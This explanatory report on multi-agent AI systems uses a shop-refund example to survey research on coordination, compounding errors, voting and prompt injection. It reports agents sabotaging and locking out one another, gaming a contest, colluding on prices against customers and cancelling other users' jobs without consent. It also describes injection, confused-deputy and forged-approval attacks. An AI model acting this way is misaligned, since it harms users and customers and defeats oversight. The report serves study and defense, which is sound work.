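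Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods. The team's freedom to choose where to look was useful, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaws. But assigning areas ensured that an agent searched the places the team skipped.

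In this kind of work, the other agents can carry on if one misses a flaw. Agents that change the same program depend on one another much more.

### Merging changes to shared code

Anthropic next asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a code repository and proposed changes through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of requests that got merged and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

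Teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while sharing a relatively large amount of work.

Judged by its merge rate alone, Opus 4.8 would have looked like a good collaborator. Working in separate files is sensible for some projects, but it is less useful when a change affects the whole program or when two agents have built parts that don't fit together.

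Anthropic also varied the instructions, giving some teams fixed roles and others an agent as chief executive. This made little difference to the games, which were all bad. They didn't run at human speed and their interfaces were hard to understand, so a high merge rate is no evidence that the finished product works.

### When copies make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and have similar contexts tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents started one early version of the game project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave agents no subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

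A repeated title is harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared service. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Checking the queue often might have been a reasonable strategy for a single agent, but it failed because all of them did it.

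Similar behaviour can also help agents work together against the interests of others, such as customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

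A vote among three copies of the payment agent would therefore be a weak check on the faulty assignment, since all three would read that order 4417 arrived broken.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, although the pricing experiment shows that agents can also use a channel for agreement to collude.

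### Ignoring the agent with the decisive fact

Giving agents different information doesn't help if the group ignores it. In a "hidden profile" test, Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also held facts that the others lacked, and these showed that the other option was right.

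Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

Much the same could happen with order 4417. Suppose three agents have read the summary about a broken order, and a fourth has seen the customer's photo of an intact lamp. If the fourth agent doesn't mention the photo, or drops the point when the others disagree, the agents will approve the wrong refund by three votes or even four.

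### Why trust has no single right setting

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows the danger of the obvious remedy, which is to make agents take a lone dissenter more seriously. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout.

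As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents did better in this test by giving one source less weight, whereas the group in the hidden-profile test needed to give one member more weight.

A small calculation shows why turning trust up or down can't solve both problems. Suppose a fourth agent contradicts three others in 100 cases. In 30 it holds a decisive fact, and in 70 it repeats a false claim. If the group follows the fourth agent with probability $q$ regardless of its evidence, the expected number of wrong decisions is

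$$30(1-q) + 70q = 30 + 40q.$$

Never following the dissenter gives 30 wrong decisions, and always following it gives 70. No setting in between gives fewer than 30. With different numbers, always following the dissenter might be best, but one kind of error would remain.

The group can do better only by working out which side is right in each case. If checking the original source shows this correctly in 90 of the 100 cases and misleads the group in the other 10, errors fall to 10. This is the main reason to include evidence and its source in a handoff. A photo of an intact lamp should count for more than three agents repeating a summary, but an unsupported claim about the lamp should not.

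Anthropic compares this with human institutions. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages deception. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no lasting record of their earlier reports. A harness could record which sources proved reliable, though a source with a good record can still be wrong about a particular order.

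### Agents with incompatible goals

Agents with accurate information can still get in each other's way because their users want different things. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of them initially had any information about the other two. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

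The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, and some when all but one gave up or the agents agreed to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent locked out the others before reversing the lockout.

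In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised, removed the harmful changes and asked for a person to step in. That was probably the best available outcome, since no agent could determine which of the three instructions should take priority.

But a truce doesn't always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest to choose the language. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own side. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, though no user had approved the contest.

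A system that lets several people assign work to agents should therefore detect overlapping tasks before they start. If two managers at the lamp shop tell their agents to set different prices for the same lamp, a shared list of open tasks would show the conflict. The agents could then ask the managers to agree on a price instead of repeatedly changing it.

### One agent for each user

Most conflicts between users are milder than this. Their requests compete for a limited resource, but a reasonable compromise exists. In 77 such scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with the team's agents allowed to message each other.

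| Environment | What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A limited budget of tokens | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

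In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal, restaurant reservation or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across the models, the coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages rarely fulfilled it.

The reasons differed. In the research environment, larger teams did less. When the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two agents in a team of 16. The budget was too small for every job, so someone had to put the most valuable ones first, and often nobody did. Teams in the software environment had a similar problem, merging changes in order of value much less consistently than the coordinator did.

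GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' research jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The group score can therefore reward behaviour that the owner of a cancelled job would object to.

In the clinic, Opus 5's main problem was failing to act on available information, rather than poor communication. In 80% of the missed cases where a patient's information arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts about urgency by the end. That agent still didn't book the patient, often choosing a later day over moving a routine appointment. In comparable runs, Opus 5 teams without direct messages did better than teams with them (81.0% against 69.5%). Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them most of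 what they needed.

For the personal assistants, the timing of messages mattered. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The harness delivered messages between the model's steps, so an agent could complete the purchase with an unread message waiting. The group fulfilled the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in that agent's context, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

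### Which remedies worked where

In the research environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the results. A lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not in the largest groups. In the software environment, telling the agents the release manager's priorities and dropping the last change from the list raised the result to 97%.

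For group orders, making a lead responsible for the purchase hardly helped. The researchers repeated failed runs with Opus 5, and 45.5% fulfilled the request on the second attempt without any remedy, so remedies should be compared with that rate. With a lead, 47.4% succeeded. When the software blocked the purchase until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Every agent on the teams was told to book urgent patients for the same day, use information that arrived through another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Only the teams received these instructions, so a coordinator might improve with them as well.

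Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, form a benchmark called MAMUBench. It is expensive to use because running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens. The main scores come from the environments' records, but Claude models judged whether agents had consent or made unsupported claims. The researchers did not check those judgments against human ones.

A coordinator isn't always possible. One agent would have to receive everyone's requests, which competing companies or patients may not want. Paliskara and colleagues also note that systems that arise on their own don't always have a team lead. A rule in the shared platform, such as the one that blocks purchases by agents with unread messages, works without a coordinator or team lead.

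### Making someone responsible for the whole

Even when a team of agents works for one user, none of them may take responsibility for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied why teams behaved less safely than single agents when building sepsis-detection software and a news recommender and when writing consulting proposals. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for failures affecting the whole system, and when problems came up, they more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as another agent's responsibility.

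Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably solve this. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system brought the system's behaviour back to that of a single agent, as did having a coordinator publish a document with the safety requirements. More capable models didn't consistently reduce the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

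In the lamp shop, the orchestrator could tell every subagent that refunds cover only broken items, and one agent could be responsible for checking the final amount against the customer's original message.

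## Calculating how errors build up

Suppose each of the six messages between agents in the refund for order 4417 has to preserve the detail that only the bulbs broke, and each does so 99% of the time. All six will preserve it about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). About one refund in 17 would be wrong, even though an inspector checking any single message would nearly always find it correct.

### When every step has to be right

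The same calculation works for any task in which one mistake ruins the result. If each step is right with probability $p$, a share $p$ of runs is still correct after the first step. The same share of those runs survives the second step, which leaves $p^2$, and so on. After $n$ steps, the probability of success is

$$P = p^n.$$

If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds in about 37% of runs. The success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$).

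| Chance that a step is right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

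The formula assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail, that nobody corrects mistakes, that all steps are equally hard, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. Real systems break these assumptions, so $p^n$ can be much too pessimistic or much too optimistic.

If the steps differ in difficulty, the chance that a run succeeds is the product of their separate probabilities. Using the average probability for every step gives too high a result. Suppose 99 steps are right 99.99% of the time and one is right only 40% of the time. The average is 99.4%, which would predict success in 54% of runs, but the true figure is just under 40%. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise it only to 40%.

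### Adding a check after each step

Suppose a check after every step finds and repairs a share $d$ of the errors. A mistake now survives only if the step is wrong and the check misses it, so the chain succeeds with probability

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $d = 0.8$, a 100-step task succeeds 82% of the time instead of 37%. The success rate falls to 50% after about 346 steps, five times as many as before.

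This calculation leaves out the damage a check can do. If the check also spoils a share $f$ of the correct steps, each step ends up right with probability $p(1-f) + (1-p)d$. With $f$ at just 1%, the 100-step task succeeds about 30% of the time, which is worse than with no check. There are 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so even a low rate of spoiled steps can outweigh the errors the check fixes. In this example, the check stops being useful once it spoils more than about 0.8% of correct steps.

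The value of $d$ also depends on what the checker can read. If the checker receives only a summary, $d$ is close to zero for errors in that summary.

### When one right answer is enough

Now take 20 subagents that are each right 95% of the time. If the task needs all 20 answers, as when each subagent checks one supplier's contract, everything is right in only 36% of runs. If all 20 work on the same question and one right answer is enough, the probability that at least one is right is

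$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.05^{20},$$

which is almost exactly 1.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. An orchestrator that picks one of the 20 at random is still right only 95% of the time. Recognition matters even more on harder problems. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 20 attempts will include at least one right answer 64% of the time. But if the test for a right answer also accepts one in ten wrong answers, the first answer it accepts is right only about a third of the time.

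Both results for the 20 subagents hold only if their errors are independent. The subagents might instead all use one database that works 95% of the time, with every subagent right when it works and wrong when it doesn't. Each subagent is still right 95% of the time. But this shared cause of failure raises the chance that all 20 are right from 36% to 95%, which helps when every answer has to be right. It also lowers the chance that at least one is right from almost 100% to 95%, which hurts when the extra agents are meant as backups.

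### Three voters and a shared mistake

Voting is a common way to use extra agents as backups. Suppose three agents each decide whether a lamp qualifies for a refund, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each agent's 10% comes from a cause common to all three, such as a misleading summary. In 5% of cases they are all wrong together. In the other 95%, each has to be wrong with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, to bring its total to 10%. The majority is wrong in about 0.8% of those cases, so the overall rate is

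$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.008 \approx 0.058.$$

The vote is now wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as before. Adding voters hardly helps, because the error rate can't fall below 5% however many there are. With the common cause, a majority of five voters is wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% if the voters were independent. Agents built on the same model tend to make similar choices, so the shop should assume some common cause until it has measured how often the voters are wrong together.

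### Voting through a million steps

Despite these limits, a system that used voting has completed one very long chain without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a chain without voting would contain about a thousand errors.

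They gave each move to a separate agent, whose context contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, they sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was old by late 2026.

The effect of the lead can be worked out by comparing two voting sequences. Suppose the right answer wins by $k$ votes. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by $k$. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one therefore wins with probability

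$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k},$$

and a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $P_{\text{step}}^{\,n}$.

When a single vote is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in a billion. The system then solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would solve it only 35% of the time. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 1,000, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Meyerson and colleagues show. A chain of a billion steps would need a lead of four. The method takes roughly three model calls per move, or a little over three million in total.

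The agents' errors were partly correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that it helped to discard answers that were too long or had the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. A developer who uses constrained decoding loses the second sign, because every answer then has a valid format.

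The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers supplied a correct strategy, the moves are similar in difficulty, and two answers either match exactly or don't. The votes are also only text. A shop could likewise have several agents propose a refund and let the harness pay only after the vote, but it couldn't let each agent call the payment tool, because the refund could then be paid more than once.

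### Steps that more votes can't fix

Voting improves accuracy only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one, because the vote tends to select the model's most common answer. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%, and a lead of five lowers it to 12%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. With single-move agents and a three-vote lead, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles that take 288 moves and none of those that take 255. The simple formula can't produce that pattern, because if every step is equally error-prone, a longer chain always fails more often. The shorter puzzle contained moves that GPT-5.2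 consistently got wrong.

Their remedy gives the model a little more context when its predictions disagree. The system first collects a batch of separate predictions for the next move and accepts the move if they all match. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before it, and the system chooses the current move by a vote among these longer predictions. On puzzles of 195 moves, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%. If the model makes the same mistake in every prediction in the first batch, however, the system will still accept the wrong move.

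The hard moves differed between models, so adding a voter built on a different model may help more than adding several copies of the first. Pushkin and Abbé suggest mixing models but didn't test it.

### What success on longer tasks reveals

Outside puzzles, it is often unclear what counts as a step, so researchers measure a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need. The chance of success is then $p^n$, with $n$ counting minutes instead of steps. Under this assumption, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about three hours and 13 minutes, and 99% of tasks lasting about nine minutes.

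Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. Hamilton used a formula that adds one number, $k$, to the constant-risk model:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{(t/h)^k},$$

where $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With $k = 1$ the risk is constant, and with a smaller $k$ it declines. For leading models, Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9. If $k$ is 0.7, an agent completes 16% of tasks four times as long as $h$, instead of the 6% that constant risk predicts. On tasks a quarter as long as $h$, it completes 77% instead of 84%.

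*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that agents become more reliable during a long task, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of all tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. Over 10 steps, the average success rate is 79%. Someone who assumed that all tasks were equally hard would predict 10% for 100 steps, but the true average is 46%, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and most of the easy ones have not. The risk of failure per step therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

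Zhao therefore tested the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had to calculate a series of numbers, each from the one before, using lists of values in the prompt. When the task ended after 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the task continued to 48 steps, it got the same first 24 right in 573 of 800 runs. The accuracy of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

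A value of $p$ measured on short tasks can therefore be too high for long ones, even if the early steps are identical. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause of the effect. This fits Meyerson and colleagues' success with very small contexts, though Zhao used artificial arithmetic and small models.

Shortening an agent's history isn't a safe way to get the same benefit. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the harness kept only a shortened history. This is compatible with Zhao's result because Zhao's longer lists contained values for later steps, while Mittal's shortened history removed some of the agent's own earlier work, which it may still have needed.

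### When an agent can repair its mistakes

A programming agent that introduces a bug at step 20 may find it at step 30. For tasks like this, what matters is whether the work is correct at the end, and not whether every step was. Suppose correct work becomes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and wrong work gets repaired with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the probability that the work is correct after step $t$, then

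$$x_{t+1} = x_t(1-e) + (1-x_t)\,r.$$

Over many steps, $x_t$ approaches $r/(e+r)$, the level at which repairs balance new errors. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, it levels off within 100 steps, and the task is then correct 91% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. Even a repair rate of 2% gives about 68% after 100 steps.

This model doesn't fit actions that nobody can reverse, such as a refund that has already reached the customer.

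It is hard to estimate how often agents repair errors. In Mittal's tests, a run that had gone wrong rarely recovered, which makes $r$ close to zero. The simple $p^n$ curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, though accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal used short synthetic tasks and mostly small or old models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

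### How far a planted error spreads

The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same calculations, framed as a loan application that passed through four roles. The table gives the share of runs that still reached the right final result, with 30 runs for each kind of fault.

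| Planted fault | Arithmetic chain | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An assignment is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false material | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents give conflicting answers | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the failure was detectable and the model did the sum itself. The last three faults gave no sign that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced much the same pattern on the arithmetic chain. Only Opus 4.8 recovered from any of the three hidden faults, and only in the runs with conflicting answers, where it reached the right result 10% of the time.

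Retrying didn't help with the hidden faults, because the fault was still in the input. Every retry therefore shared a common cause of failure, as in the voting example. Retrying helps when a connection is lost, but not when the input contains a false summary.

Chen and colleagues also planted one error early in chains of three to seven stages and counted how many later stages it corrupted. Excluding tool faults, the average rose from 0.93 stages in three-stage chains to 4.67 in seven-stage chains. This happened because longer chains had more stages to corrupt, not because the error spread more readily. The error could reach at most one later stage in the shortest chains and five in the longest, and it corrupted about 93% of those stages in both.

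That result comes partly from the test's design. If each stage has to use the previous number, a wrong number will make the next one wrong too. The test also used one model working through the stages in turn, with the faults written into its prompts, rather than a real team of agents. The test is therefore better evidence about which faults a model detects than about how far errors spread in a working system.

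Its most practical finding is that the model recovered from far more faults when it had a trusted copy of the earlier value. With that copy and permission to correct errors, it recovered from 67% of the faults that were not tool failures, compared with 8% without the copy. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the trusted value rather than from the model detecting the fault. This further supports including the customer's own words in every handoff.

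### Whether later agents correct earlier ones

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to show errors decreasing along a chain of agents rather than spreading. They had chains of agents write and revise answers on ten topics, and scored each answer for unsupported claims, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents.

But the three agents ran on different models, so part of the improvement could come from the change of model. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, which means that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always came last in the three-agent chains. In a smaller comparison that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished between 0.326 and 0.338. This is better than GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 in first position, so some correction probably took place,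 but less than the main result suggests.

The revisions also lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and removed some claims instead of correcting them. An agent can reduce its share of unsupported claims by writing less, which is a poor outcome if it leaves out the claim that the lamp is fine.

### Predicting spread from each agent's response

The formulas so far treat a step as either right or wrong. But messages between agents are often partly wrong, and the next agent may copy the error, reduce it or make it worse. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPA, a method that measures these responses separately for each agent and combines them to predict the effect on the whole system.

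They run each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model compares the two runs and scores the differences in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1. From many such pairs, they estimate two maps for every agent. The input map $A$ describes how differences in the source material and in other agents' messages combine in the agent's input. The response map $M$ describes how a difference in the input changes the output:

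$$x^{\text{in}} = A f, \qquad x^{\text{out}} = M x^{\text{in}},$$

where $f$ lists the differences that reach the agent.

Consider a policy agent that reads a customer summary and reports to a payment agent, which also receives the summary. With invented numbers and just one kind of error, the calculation goes like this:

1. The planted error changes the policy agent's input by 0.40.
2. The policy agent passes on half of that, so its output changes by 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20.
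3. The payment agent's input takes 0.9 of the change in the policy agent's message and 0.3 of the change in the summary: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.30.
4. The payment agent passes on 0.6 of its input change, so the final output changes by 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

Combining the maps gives the same result in one line:

$$(0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3) \times 0.40 = 0.18.$$

The first product is the part of the final change that comes through the policy agent, and the second is the part that comes from the summary going directly to the payment agent. If only the policy agent had received the faulty summary, the final change would have been 0.108. A designer can therefore estimate the effect of closing one route before rebuilding the system.

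REPA tracks four kinds of error at once: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material. The maps are therefore matrices, which allow one kind of error to cause another. With only factual errors and invented content, for example, the policy agent's response might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

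The input contains only a factual error, but the output also contains invented content, perhaps because the agent made up an explanation for the false claim.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six team structures and three Qwen models. They compared its predictions with the measured changes using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. REPA's correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that predicts the final change from the planted error without using the team's structure.

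The method predicts the size of a change less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. A designer can use it to find out which arrangement is more sensitive to an error, but a predicted change of 0.18 doesn't mean that 18% of refunds will be wrong.

In the same experiments, a factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in a single agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. If the lamp shop can verify only one text, it should probably choose the one that every agent reads.

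Yu and colleagues also used their estimates to choose which agent should receive extra documents from a search. Giving them to that agent alone raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with no search and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was a little less accurate with one of the three models. It is not yet known whether the estimates work as well for other model families or for teams that change their structure during a run.

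### Choosing a calculation and finding its numbers

The right formula depends mainly on what happens after a mistake.

| Situation | Calculation | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Any mistake spoils the result, and nobody can undo it | $p^n$, or the product of the separate probabilities if steps differ | The error rate of each kind of step, in tasks of realistic length |
| A check comes before a mistake takes effect | $(1-(1-p)(1-d))^n$ | The share of real errors it catches, and the share of correct steps it spoils |
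| Later steps can repair earlier ones | $r/(e+r)$ for long tasks | How often work breaks and how often it gets repaired |
| One right answer is enough | $1-(1-p)^n$ | How often the test accepts a wrong answer |
| Several agents vote | The voting formula, plus the rate of common errors | How often the agents are wrong together |
| Agents pass on partly wrong text | Response maps | Changes in inputs and outputs between paired runs |

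The measurements need more data than people often expect. Suppose the shop checks 300 messages between agents and finds none that lost an important detail. The error rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 300 messages. With six messages per refund, up to about 6% of refunds could be wrong, which is as many as 585 wrong payments a month for a shop that makes 10,000 refunds.

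Examining 3,000 messages without finding an error would lower the limit to about 60 wrong payments. A price check before payment that catches 90% of the errors would have the same effect.

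## Stopping outside text from directing actions

The calculations above assume that mistakes are accidental, but a customer can also cause one on purpose. Someone who wants more than €24 for order 4417 can write an email designed to mislead the shop's agents, and can keep sending new versions until one works. An error rate measured on ordinary complaints doesn't predict how often such emails succeed.

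### Why a model can mistake information for an instruction

The shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the order record and the customer's email all reach the orchestrator's model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but they are tokens too and don't enforce anything. A payment program keeps its code separate from the data it processes, so nothing a customer types into an address field should change what the program does. A language model has no such barrier, so any text in its context can influence what it writes next.

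The shop can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every request in an email, because the refund depends on the email and asking for money back is legitimate. The customer may report what broke and ask for a refund, but only the shop may decide what qualifies. The model has to tell from the text alone whether an email is reporting a problem and asking for a refund or trying to decide what qualifies.

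Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction, even though the harness supplied it as information. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to put text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a tool result. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble attempts to manipulate people, using a plausible story instead of an obvious command.

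*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which a customer usually can't. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

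### How an agent without payment rights can cause a payment

Suppose the shop adds an agent that reads emails and summarizes them for the payment subagent. The email agent can't issue refunds because it has no payment tool, but the payment subagent can. If a summary includes an instruction from an email, the payment subagent receives it as a request from another agent in the system. The payment subagent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

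Multi-agent systems are vulnerable because their agents usually establish trust through ordinary language instead of strict message types or access lists, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four of six agents exceeded their assigned role in at least one test, despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Signing each message and attaching a record of its origin and earlier contributors reduced successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%.

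A signature proves who sent a message, but the sender may have been misled. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of agents in which a validator approved tasks and an executor carried them out. They replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved everything. All the unsafe tasks ran without further protection, but none ran when the executor also checked each action against a separate list of permitted actions. Signed approvals alone made no difference if the attacker had the signing key.

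In the lamp shop, the payment tool should therefore check whether the refund is allowed, and not just whether the policy subagent approved it.

Safin and colleagues also placed a forged approval in a document that an honest validator would read about. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it rejected 49% of the legitimate ones. An extra model call that removed claims of prior approval cut this to 7%, but the validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks. The permission check blocked those tasks.

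### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to weigh instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training them to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) ranked system and user instructions above data, and data above the model's own responses. It compared ways of marking these ranks, including adding the rank to the numbers that represent each token.

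Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported no successful injections against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But more training examples don't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

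Such figures depend on the number of attempts. In one test of the older Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others, but a customer who can send 200 emails still has a much better chance than one who sends only one.

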